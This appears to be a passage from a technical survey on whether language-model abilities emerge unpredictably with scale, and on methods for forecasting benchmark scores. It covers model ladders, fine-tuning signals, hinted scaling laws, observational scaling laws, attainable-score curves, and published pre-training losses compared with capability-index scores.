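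Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact matching had created the clusters. They rescored each answer with a continuous metric, the loss on its worst token, and the clusters remained. They also found a real threshold in the number of layers. Successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, well below the depth at which most runs succeeded. A plot with one run per size would probably have overestimated the minimum size needed for the ability.

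Repeating this with large models would cost too much, so they approximated it with two small open models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values 80 times, and each time continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions in the mix, the 0.5-billion-parameter versions split into a cluster near 0% accuracy and another at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter versions all scored around chance or better. The clusters persisted when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, but they differed mainly in whether the models had learned to reply with one of the four letters. The experiment therefore shows a jump in the ability to answer in the required form, which is a much weaker result than a jump in knowledge.

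Baherwani, Chen and colleagues looked for a mechanism behind the jumps in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026). They used Pythia, a series of open models with copies saved throughout training, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds per size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. All ten models succeeded at each of the two largest sizes, but some of the smaller models never did. In the models that succeeded, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose abruptly during training. The timing of the rise varied between seeds, but it came earlier on average in larger models.

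The rise coincided with a change in attention, the part of a transformer that selects which earlier tokens to use. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 components from just after the rise and inserted them into the copy of the model saved just before it. This recovered most of the improvement. The rise therefore reflects a real change inside the network, and it appears in a continuous measure. However, the tests used single prompts and very small models.

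The loss on ordinary text gives little warning of such changes. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) grouped training examples by how their losses changed over time and found frequent breakthroughs on particular groups while the overall loss fell smoothly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them. It leaves open which jumps in behavior reflect a real change of mechanism.

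### Sharpness and unpredictability are different problems

A sharp change can be predictable. If a task needs a known number of layers, a forecaster can tell which models are too shallow for it. If a hidden score rises as a log s + b and the passing threshold is τ, the model will pass when log s reaches (τ − b)/a, and a forecaster can estimate a and b from smaller models. In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, Barak (2023) compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle, whose jump height grows steadily with training while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises suddenly.

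A gradual change can also be unpredictable. The probabilities on a multiple-choice question can all change smoothly while accuracy remains hard to forecast, and PaLM's smooth average did not show which tasks would improve next. Showing that a jump disappears under another metric therefore answers the claim that abilities appear suddenly, but not most of the claim that they are unpredictable. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist, objected in Quanta Magazine that the 2023 paper does not explain how to predict when a metric will jump, or which metrics will, so the abilities are "still unpredictable".

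Anyone can straighten a rising curve by rescaling the vertical axis after seeing all the points, but a forecaster has to choose the metric first and then predict a larger model's score on it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo rescored models that already existed, including the largest ones, so they did not make such a forecast. They did show that a score of zero on a short exact-match test is poor evidence that a small model has made no progress. This gives forecasters a reason to collect finer scores and use larger test sets, as several later prediction methods require.

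The finer scores are useful only if forecasters can convert them back into the result that matters. Someone who needs a correct sum or a working program gets little from an answer with one wrong token. For this reason, Barak argues that not all emergence is a mirage. Long reasoning succeeds only if every step is right. A forecaster who knows the steps and can measure each one separately can calculate the probability of completing them all, but often nobody knows how to divide a task into such steps before some model has solved it. Barak concludes that even an exact prediction of the next model's loss may not reveal which new tasks that model will solve.

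The evidence that some jumps are real also has limited use in forecasting. Loss thresholds and clusters of training runs show that some jumps would appear under any reasonable metric, but the known examples come mostly from small models or from thresholds that researchers found afterwards. They do suggest that some forecasts should give a probability of success instead of a single expected score. All of these methods apply only to tasks that someone has thought to test. Wei points out in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that developers train these models only to predict the next word and do not specify the abilities that emerge, and that nobody has tested every possible task.

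## Can small training runs predict a larger model's scores?

Developers are better placed to forecast than outsiders who study published models. Before an expensive training run, they can train a series of small models, called a model ladder, using the same recipe, and test each one in as much detail as they like. A ladder removes the differences in design, training text and prompting that complicate comparisons between published models. Developers still have to predict the large model's score from the small models' results, even though small models often score close to zero.

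### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known forecasts of this kind. The first was of GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training text. OpenAI trained smaller models by the same methods, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a power law with a floor, L(C) = aC^b + c, to their losses. It made the forecast soon after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and the forecast was very accurate.

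The second was a forecast of scores on HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for a short Python function. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that succeed. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI fitted

−(average of ln pass rate) = α / C^k

This has the same form as the formula Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used for exact-match scoring. The logarithm of the pass rate changes smoothly even while the pass rate is still close to zero.

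But a pass rate of zero has no logarithm, so OpenAI could use only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in many attempts. A problem with a true pass rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 10,000 attempts to solve once. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and registered its predictions before GPT-4's training finished. The published plot shows the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

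OpenAI's forecast is stronger evidence than most back-tests because OpenAI registered the predictions in advance and extrapolated over three orders of magnitude. But the forecast was for the average logarithm of the pass rate, while users see the average pass rate. Pass rates of 90% and 10% on two problems have the same average logarithm as 30% on both, but their average is 50%. The forecast also excludes the problems that small models could not solve, which are where a new ability would show.

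OpenAI gave Hindsight Neglect as an example of a task that remained hard to predict. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. In the worked examples, every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. The test question describes a bet whose outcome does not match its odds, such as a good bet that lost, so a model that judges by the outcome gets it wrong. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extending the curve from the smaller models would have predicted a change in the wrong direction, as it would have for PaLM on similar tasks.

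### Predicting the loss first, then the score

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, split the forecast into two fits. Their intermediate quantity is the task loss, which is the model's loss on the text of the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. The first fit has the form of the Chinchilla law, with new constants for each task. The second is a sigmoid that turns task loss L into a score:

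score = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

To forecast a large model, they put its planned parameters and tokens into the first fit and the resulting loss into the second.

Bhagia and colleagues trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, using four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and training each size on four amounts of text, from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. They used the ladder to predict the scores of two larger models from the open OLMo 2 family, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. The ladder took 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP, about 1% of the compute for the two larger models together. The 7-billion-parameter model used roughly 80 times as much compute as the largest run on the ladder, and the 13-billion-parameter model used roughly 200 times as much.

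Over eight multiple-choice tasks, the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller target model and 4.2 for the larger. On four tasks, both forecasts were within 2 points. When Bhagia and colleagues predicted the score directly from parameters and tokens in a single fit, the average error was over 30 points. In the two-step method, the second fit predicts score from loss. It has much more data than the first because it can use every checkpoint (a copy of a model saved during training), and there were about 1,400 of these. They also added an artificial point with a loss of zero and a score of 100%, which helps to fix the top of the curve, far above the small models' scores.

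Splitting the forecast also shows which step went wrong. The table gives the errors for the 13-billion-parameter model, as percentages of the true loss or score.

| Task | Error in predicted loss | Error in predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| HellaSwag | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 18.5% | 4.7% |
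| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.9% | 7.8% |
| ARC Easy | 16.0% | 11.4% |
| ARC Challenge | 9.4% | 17.5% |

On OpenBookQA, the predicted loss was nearly right, so the error came from the second step. On CommonsenseQA, the predicted loss was far off but the predicted score was not. Forecasts are most sensitive to errors in the predicted loss when the target model is near the midpoint of the sigmoid, where scores change fastest. Suppose scores run from 25% to 100% and k is 10. An error of 0.05 in the loss shifts the predicted score by about 9 points at the midpoint, but by less than 2 points when the loss is 0.3 away from it.

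Some of these failures were foreseeable. Across ten tasks, forecasts for the 7-billion-parameter model tended to have larger errors on tasks where the loss of a 1.3-billion-parameter ladder model fluctuated more over its last ten checkpoints (a correlation of 0.82). A developer can measure these fluctuations before training the large model.

The task loss ignores the wrong options, although Schaeffer and colleagues had identified them as the reason multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. Bhagia and colleagues tried an intermediate loss that includes them, but it raised the prediction error on MMLU from about 1% to about 20%. Their good results also depend on the test format. They computed the loss of each option separately and took the option with the lowest loss as the model's answer. Even small models score better than chance this way. In the format that OpenAI used for GPT-4, the model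 sees all the options and names a letter, an ability that models lack until they have several billion parameters.

The first step has since worked over a longer extrapolation. FriendliAI's *About Delphi* describes a ladder that Marin, an open research project, released in 2026. The Marin team registered a forecast of the loss for a run of 10^23 FLOP, using 300 times less compute than that run, and the forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss.

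### How many tasks follow a smooth trend?

Bhagia and colleagues left out two common benchmarks because their results were too noisy, so the ladder's success on eight tasks doesn't show how often the method would work. The 2025 study by Lourie and colleagues, which judged 18 of 46 tasks predictable, covers more tasks but defines success differently. A task counted as predictable if its scores lay close to the curve

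score = a · e^(cL) + b

where L is the loss on general text. This is a straight line once the loss has been exponentiated. The other 28 tasks got worse with scale, changed direction, showed no trend, were too noisy, or followed a sigmoid.

The resulting 39% is evidence that a forecaster cannot assume one simple curve for every benchmark, but it does not measure the share of tasks that a ladder can forecast. It could overstate that share, because the test checked for a close fit to all the models and not for accurate predictions of larger models held out of the fit. It could also understate it, because the test counted tasks with sigmoid trends as failures, and the second step of the ladder method uses a sigmoid.

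Their other comparisons show that the same task can produce different trends in different sets of models. They plotted scores from two research groups' models, on ten tasks both groups had used, against loss on the same text. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in one set and followed a clean curve in the other, where the questions had more answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one set, apparently because those models covered too narrow a range of losses.

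The text used to measure the loss can also change the result. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on one web collection seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another. The order reversed when Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on computer code instead of web text. A curve fitted to one series of small training runs may therefore not apply after a developer changes the training text or the test format.

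### Fine-tuning as an early detector

No choice of curve helps if every model on the ladder scores at chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, looked for an earlier signal by fine-tuning models, which means training them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models rose above chance at a higher loss than models given only a few-shot prompt, so the ability appeared in weaker models. With more fine-tuning examples, it appeared in even weaker ones.

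To turn this into a forecast, Snell and colleagues described the score as flat until the loss falls to some value E and rising in a straight line after that:

score = B + A · max(E − L, 0)

They express E, the loss at which a model begins to succeed, in terms of the number of fine-tuning examples D, as E = k(ln D)^α + c. They fit all the constants together, then set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt. This gives an estimate of the loss at which a model should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

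They fitted this law to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The tasks were MMLU, CommonsenseQA, GSM8K (school mathematics word problems) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). All four predictions were within 0.1 of the true loss, which was their standard for success. This standard is loose, because under the Chinchilla law, models with 3 billion and 13 billion parameters trained on the same text differ in loss by about 0.1. Many of the errors were much smaller, though.

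Snell and colleagues also withheld the later checkpoints to measure how far ahead the method works. It predicted the starting point from models with 4.3 times less compute on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on CoLA and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA. If compute grows fourfold a year, the rate Forethought cited, those gaps amount to between about six months' and a year's warning. They noted that this range is far short of the thousandfold range in OpenAI's forecast, which applied only to problems that small models could already solve.

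Snell and colleagues also made a prediction for APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which Meta's Llama 2 models solved at most 0.16% of problems. After fine-tuning these models, the researchers estimated that a larger Llama 2 would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody has been able to check this prediction because the largest Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters. The range allows for uncertainty about the loss at which success begins, but converting that loss to a parameter count depends on a separate scaling law.

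The method requires training examples for the task. Its inventors do not know why fine-tuning has this effect, and they suspect the method will work less well on tasks that combine many skills, such as those given to AI agents.

### Giving small models part of the solution

*Hinted Scaling Laws*, which a group at Stanford published in November 2026, makes the test easier and leaves the models unchanged. A hint level H controls how much help a model gets, and H = 0 is the original test. In one version, the prompt contains the first part of a worked solution. In another, it contains the whole solution with some words masked. Both leave out the final answer. The third version, logit mixing, gets its hints from a stronger model, the teacher. Before drawing each token, the researchers add H times the teacher's raw scores for the possible next tokens to the small model's own scores.

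Scores rose smoothly with the hint level, even for models that scored almost nothing without help. The Stanford group therefore fitted one sigmoid in both compute and hints:

score = max(F, B + (A − B) / (1 + e^−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)))

C is the logarithm of compute or parameters, A is the ceiling, B is the lower end of the sigmoid and F is a flat floor for the weakest models. The formula adds compute and hints in the exponent, so one can substitute for the other. If β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 6, for example, raising H by 0.5 has the same effect as 1.5 orders of magnitude more compute. Small models with large hints supply scores from the middle and top of the curve, which ordinary early data lack. To forecast a larger model's score, the researchers put its C into the fitted formula and set H to zero.

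The main test used the Delphi ladder, which has twelve levels of compute from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. On GSM8K without hints, scores stayed near zero until 10^22 FLOP, and the largest model scored 25.9%. With logit mixing, a fit to models of up to 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of the largest model's compute, predicted that score to within 3 points. A standard sigmoid fitted to the same models' unhinted scores was off by 13 points, half the actual score. Including models of up to 10^22 FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points.

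The researchers also tested four families of post-trained models on AIME (a mathematics competition) and part of Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard expert questions). For these tests, they averaged the forecasts from the two versions that show part of the solution. Across these families and Delphi, the median error fell from 21 points with the standard sigmoid to 4.3 with hints, and the hinted forecast was closer in 17 of 19 comparisons. In the most extreme case, the standard fit to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score nearly 100% on AIME, but it scored 12%. The hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

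On this ladder, the two-step method did no better than a sigmoid fitted to near-zero scores, which is a weak baseline. Its second step was fitted to the same near-zero scores, so it predicted a flat line and missed by 16 to 24 points. Adding stronger models from other developers fixed the second step, but small errors in the predicted loss then produced large errors in the predicted score because the target model was on the steep part of the curve.

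Hints that make a test easier are useful for prediction only if they help better models more. As a control, the Stanford group replaced a model's answer with the correct one with probability H. All models that score zero without hints then have the same hinted score, so the hints don't show which of them is closer to succeeding.

The method's success on GSM8K also depended on repeated training runs. For every level of compute below the largest, the researchers averaged three runs with different random seeds. Over nine fits that included progressively larger models, the average error was 3.3 points, but it rose to 10.2 with one run per level, and few developers train each size three times. When the two versions without a teacher extrapolated a long way on this ladder, one forecast far too low and the other far too high, so their errors partly cancelled in the average.

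The method needs worked solutions or a stronger teacher, which limits what it can forecast. For AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, the researchers generated solutions with leading models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and they kept only exam questions for which they could get a correct solution. The abilities they forecast were therefore new to the models on the ladder, but other AI models already had them. A frontier developer would need human experts to write the solutions.

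The main comparison also left out family-benchmark pairs in which every model scored zero without hints, because the researchers considered the prediction trivial. But a forecaster does not know in advance that the larger models will also fail. Without such cases, the 4.3-point median is little help in judging how often hints would wrongly predict that larger models will gain an ability. The comparison also left out pairs in which every model scored above zero, for which ordinary fits may be good enough.

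### Extrapolating a run that has already started

Once a developer has begun to train the large model, its early scores can help predict its later ones. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* trains a small neural network to continue such score curves without assuming a sigmoid or any other formula. The network's inputs are the scores so far, the compute used between them and the probabilities that the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens of ordinary text. Its training data came from 144 runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. From the first 20% of each new run, the network predicted scores on 66 tasks for the rest. Its uncertainty estimates were also good, with 77.6% of the true scores falling within ranges meant to contain 80%.

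Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, measured how closely a model follows an expert's solution instead of whether it can produce one. They fed the solution to the model and recorded, for example, how often the expert's next token was among the model's top five guesses. They combined ten such statistics with eight ways of weighting the tokens to get 80 proxy metrics. For each benchmark, they chose the metric whose early values best predicted its own later values, then fitted a curve from that metric to the score. They tested this on one 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3-7B, using the first 80,000 training steps to predict its scores after 1.4 million.

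The table compares these forecasts with the two that start from smaller models.

| Method | Data used | Forecast | Error in points | Error of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagia and colleagues | 16 small models | Two larger models | 3.8 and 4.2 (mean) | Over 30 (single fit) |
| *Hinted Scaling Laws* | Smallest models in a family, with hints | Largest model in the family | 4.3 (median) | 21 (standard sigmoid) |
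| *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* | First 20% of a run, plus other runs | Remaining 80% | 1.99 (mean) | 3.56 (logistic law) |
| Patel and colleagues | First 80,000 steps of a run | Score after 1.4 million steps | 2.4 (mean) | 5.9 (loss), 5.5 (compute) |

The last two methods have smaller errors partly because their task is easier. They start from measurements of the model they are forecasting, and they extrapolate across at most a factor of 5 and about 18 in compute, respectively, compared with 1,000 in the hinted forecast on Delphi. The neural network's average error also includes checkpoints soon after the cut-off, when scores have had little time to change. On MMLU, always guessing the average score from the training runs gives an error of only 3.9 points, compared with 3.6 for the logistic law and 2.0 for the network. The logistic law had one advantage because the researchers gave it the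 true future loss.

Patel and colleagues' average combines very different results across benchmarks. The proxy metric beat both alternatives on five of the ten benchmarks. On HellaSwag it was off by 0.3 points, while the forecast from loss was off by 9.4. But on ARC Easy it was off by 4.9 points, and the forecast from loss by 0.1. All ten results come from a single training run, and Patel and colleagues have not tested whether the curves hold from one model size to another.

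Both methods could help a developer decide whether to continue the run, or predict the finished model's scores early, but neither can help the developer decide whether to start it.

### Choosing between designs

Small models are more useful for comparing options than for predicting scores. Patel and colleagues ranked 25 collections of training text by a proxy metric, using models as small as 4 million parameters. For over 85% of pairs, they correctly picked the collection that would give a 1-billion-parameter model the higher average score, using about a hundred-thousandth of that model's compute. Ranking the collections by the small models' benchmark scores took roughly 10,000 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy.

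In *Small-Scale Experiments*, the 2026 study that found loss laws in models of only a few million parameters, Lourie and colleagues explain why such models need so much tuning. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen training settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who tries only a few settings will probably find a good one for the larger models but not for the smaller ones, which distorts the scaling curve.

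Lourie and colleagues then compared two places to put a transformer's normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. One design, pre-norm, was better at all the sizes they tested. The fitted scaling laws predicted that the other design would overtake it at larger sizes if each law had its own loss floor, but that pre-norm would stay ahead if both laws had the same floor. The researchers preferred pre-norm because it was easier to tune and because the laws are most reliable near the data, so their conclusion does not depend on the extrapolation.

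Comparisons of model designs can use loss alone if the training text stays the same, because models with equal loss then have similar abilities. A design that reaches a given loss with less compute also reaches those abilities with less compute, even if nobody knows beforehand what they will be. If the training text changes, models with equal loss may differ in ability. Lourie and colleagues conclude that in that case, without reliable laws for benchmark scores, small experiments have "limited ability to predict large-scale outcomes".

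## Can results from many developers' models forecast the next one?

Forecasters outside the large laboratories rarely have a ladder of models that differ only in size. Developers who publish their models usually release three to five sizes, too few to fit a curve reliably. Forecasters can get many more data points by pooling models from many developers, and testing these models costs far less than training them. But the pooled models differ in design, training text and post-training as well as size, so forecasters need a common scale to compare them.

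### Epoch AI's back-tests

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) pools 36 models of 11 designs, whose training compute spans five orders of magnitude. Like the ladder forecasts, the method estimates a model's loss from its parameter and token counts, then uses a sigmoid to convert that loss to a benchmark score.

Epoch AI converts each model's estimated loss into "scaled compute", the compute needed to reach that loss with the best balance of parameters and training text. Under the Chinchilla law, for example, a model with 15 billion parameters trained on 1.2 trillion tokens would have had the same loss as GPT-3 with a third of the compute. GPT-3 is therefore plotted at about 1 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 3 × 10^23. Scaled compute accounts for the amount of training text but not its quality, because the loss is estimated only from the numbers of parameters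 and tokens.

Epoch AI back-tested the sigmoid by fitting it to the weaker models and comparing its predictions with the stronger models' scores. On overall scores for MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (a selection of difficult BIG-bench tasks), extending the curve by one order of magnitude gave a mean error of 6 points, and extending it further gave larger errors. Whether 6 points is a small error depends on where the models are on the curve. A logistic with a floor of 25% and a steepness of 2 gains almost 29 points over the order of magnitude that ends at its midpoint, but only 8 points between one and two orders of magnitude above the midpoint.

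The method also needs data from models that have already made some progress. When scores rose steeply, Epoch AI could not predict them far ahead from low-scoring models alone, a common problem when extrapolating from the early part of an S-curve.

Single tasks were harder to predict. Epoch AI's error was below 10% on over half of them but much larger on some, especially multiple-choice tasks. Its forecasts still did better than a baseline that used each task's average score. Vance had found almost no link between PaLM's successive gains on a task, and Epoch AI attributes such negative results to the small number of models in earlier analyses. The two findings are compatible, since Vance predicted gains between three models and Epoch AI predicted scores from a longer series.

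The report also forecast that future models would pass the human level of 80% on BIG-bench at about 6 × 10^25 FLOP of scaled compute, with a 90% chance of doing so by 5 × 10^26. These figures are 3 and 25 times the compute that Epoch AI estimated for GPT-4. If compute grows fourfold a year, the two are about 18 months apart.

### Observational scaling laws

Two models with the same number of parameters and training tokens get the same scaled compute, even if one was trained better than the other. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses each model's scores on ordinary benchmarks, instead of scaled compute, to place it on the axis.

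They collected results for 77 base models (models without post-training) from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K (mathematics problems) and HumanEval (programming problems). They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model, then the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation, and so on.

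The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation. Ruan and colleagues call it general capability. It is a weighted average of all eight scores, with the largest weights on GSM8K and MMLU. The second component gives positive weight to mathematics and programming and a large negative weight to HellaSwag, and the third mostly reflects programming. Together, the three explained about 97% of the variation, so three numbers can summarize a model's eight scores with little loss.

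The law has two parts:

S = θ_f · log C + ν_f

logit(score) = β · S + α

S stands for a model's three component values and C for its training compute. Each family f has its own constants θ and ν. The constants α and β depend on the task being predicted but are the same for every family. Families can therefore differ in how efficiently they turn compute into general capability, but two models with the same S should do equally well on a new task, whoever built them.

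The first part fits well within each model family, where compute explained over 90% of the variation in the first component, but the slopes differed widely. Meta's Llama 2 models gained 0.52 for each tenfold increase in compute, while its older OPT models gained 0.13. At those rates, an OPT model would need 10,000 times more compute to make the gain that a Llama 2 model makes with 10 times more. To put all the models on one axis, Ruan and colleagues estimate how much compute a Llama 2 model would need to match each one. Judged on the first component alone, an OPT model trained with 10^23 FLOP matches a Llama 2 model trained with about 3 × 10^22 FLOP.

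For the main tests, Ruan and colleagues fitted the law to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model (8.4 × 10^22 FLOP) and predicted the other 30. Four of the tasks came from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities. On the two arithmetic tasks, too many of the 47 models already had nearly perfect scores, so Ruan and colleagues cut the compute limit to a quarter of its original value and left GSM8K out of the components. The table compares the law's typical errors on the held-out models (root mean square, in points) with those of a sigmoid fitted directly to training compute.

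| Task | Sigmoid in training compute | Observational law |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

With so many models plotted, the scores that had seemed to jump followed steep but smooth sigmoids. They had seemed to jump partly because earlier plots had only a few, widely spaced models.

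The law also worked for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. Ruan and colleagues held out the top tenth of models on two agent benchmarks, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard. The typical errors were 1.5 points on AgentBench and 6 on AgentBoard, but one or two test models are weak evidence. These scores could not have been predicted from compute, because the developers had not published it. The programming benchmark HumanEval had a large weight in both fits, which suggests that programming ability matters a great deal for agents.

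They also predicted how much chain-of-thought prompting would help on GSM8K. Using only the weaker models, they fitted one curve to scores with ordinary prompts and another to scores with worked reasoning. The gap between the curves predicted fairly well how much stronger models would gain. Sampling five chains of reasoning and taking the most common answer added less, and that gain grew more slowly with capability.

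Ruan and colleagues ran their most demanding check after publication. In September 2024, they applied the formulas they had fixed in May to 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The predictions held up, which rules out that they had adjusted the method until it fitted the test models.

But the law needs a model's benchmark scores to predict anything else about it. The 2024 test showed that someone with Llama 3.1's scores on eight common benchmarks can estimate its scores on other tasks, but not that anyone could have predicted its abilities before Meta trained it. That would require the first equation, and therefore θ and ν for a family that may not exist yet. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their laws do not apply directly to pre-training decisions. They also assume that all models in a family are equally efficient and that no benchmark questions have leaked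 into the training text.

### What a compute budget can achieve

Most people use post-trained models, and post-training adds another source of variation. Thousands of published models are variants of a few base models, and variants of the same base model have the same pre-training compute but very different scores. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore asked what score a developer could attain with a given amount of pre-training compute, rather than what the average score would be. They used about 5,000 existing results and more than 2,000 of their own, for open models from 2022 to 2026.

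For each benchmark, Zhang and colleagues estimated the 98th percentile of scores as a function of pre-training compute. The curve is again a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute, constrained so that more compute never lowers it. The fitting program penalizes a score above the curve 49 times as heavily as a score equally far below it, so the total penalty is smallest when about 2% of the models are above the curve. They preferred the 98th percentile to the highest score at each level of compute because a few outliers would distort the maximum.

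To check whether the curves held over time, they divided the models into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025, fitted a curve to one period and tested it on the next. The table gives the results of these tests and the attainable scores for a budget of 10^24 FLOP, from a fit to all four periods.

| Benchmark | Content | Attainable score | Curve over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Difficult BIG-bench tasks | 70% | Stable |
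| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 56% | Stable |
| MUSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% | Stable |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% | Moved somewhat |
| MATH Level 5 | Hardest competition problems | 54% | Moved up |

On the four stable benchmarks, the share of newer models below the old curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. But this test detects a curve that is too low much more easily than one that is too high, because a curve drawn far too high would have all the newer models below it and still miss the target by only 2 points. The fitting penalty also takes into account how far models are from the curve. On the next period's models, it was 21% lower for the sigmoid than for a flat line that doesn't depend on compute, so knowing the compute helps moderately.

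The tests also used only levels of compute that the earlier models already covered. They show that a curve can hold for new models released over several months, but not that it can be extended to models trained with more compute.

Zhang and colleagues then tested 2,400 models, released up to March 2026, that had never been on the leaderboards they used. The older curves still lay above nearly all the best scores, except in mathematics, where the curve rose mainly at the high-compute end. A separate fit by parameter count shows a much larger change. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated attainable score on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose only from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage.

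Small models could improve at mathematics even though the curve hardly moved at low compute, because a small model can be trained with a lot of compute. Training a 13-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10^22 FLOP on 1 trillion tokens and 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP on 20 trillion. Some of the gain at a fixed size may therefore reflect longer training. If so, parameter count is a worse guide than compute, though the relationship between compute and mathematics performance also changed.

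Leaked exam questions could also have raised the mathematics scores. Zhang and colleagues looked for this in 90 models by predicting results on the 2025 AIME competition from results on an older set of problems. Models released after the competition did slightly better than predicted, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). Leaked questions may still have had a modest effect.

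### Why size and compute have become weaker guides

OpenAI trained the GPT-3 series with one design and one collection of text, so parameter count was a good stand-in for everything else. Across developers, differences in data and training methods can outweigh a difference in compute. Zhang and colleagues found that base models trained with more compute often scored lower than those trained with less. The scores of the best post-trained models rose more consistently with compute, but the benefit of post-training varied by subject. Base models were close to the attainable score on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval.

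A model can also do better by reasoning at greater length before it answers. This takes more computation at the time of use, which is not counted in the model's parameters or training compute. PaLM, for example, gained from chain-of-thought prompts without further training. Developers now use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason this way, but the timing has differed between companies. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread opened in 2024, that reasoning models roughly doubled OpenAI's rate of improvement in 2024, and that Anthropic's rate doubled only in late 2025, possibly for the same reason. If so, each company's models would have been a poor basis for predicting the other's in the year between.

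Pooling models by measured loss could avoid these problems, because loss reflects the quality of the training text and the efficiency of the design. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed loss as a measure for comparing developers and published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied two weeks later with Anthropic's figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training, but notes that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

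The table combines losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains that the index, unlike Ruan and colleagues' law, assumes no relation between compute and performance. The table's numbers come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post.

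| Model | Pre-training loss | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

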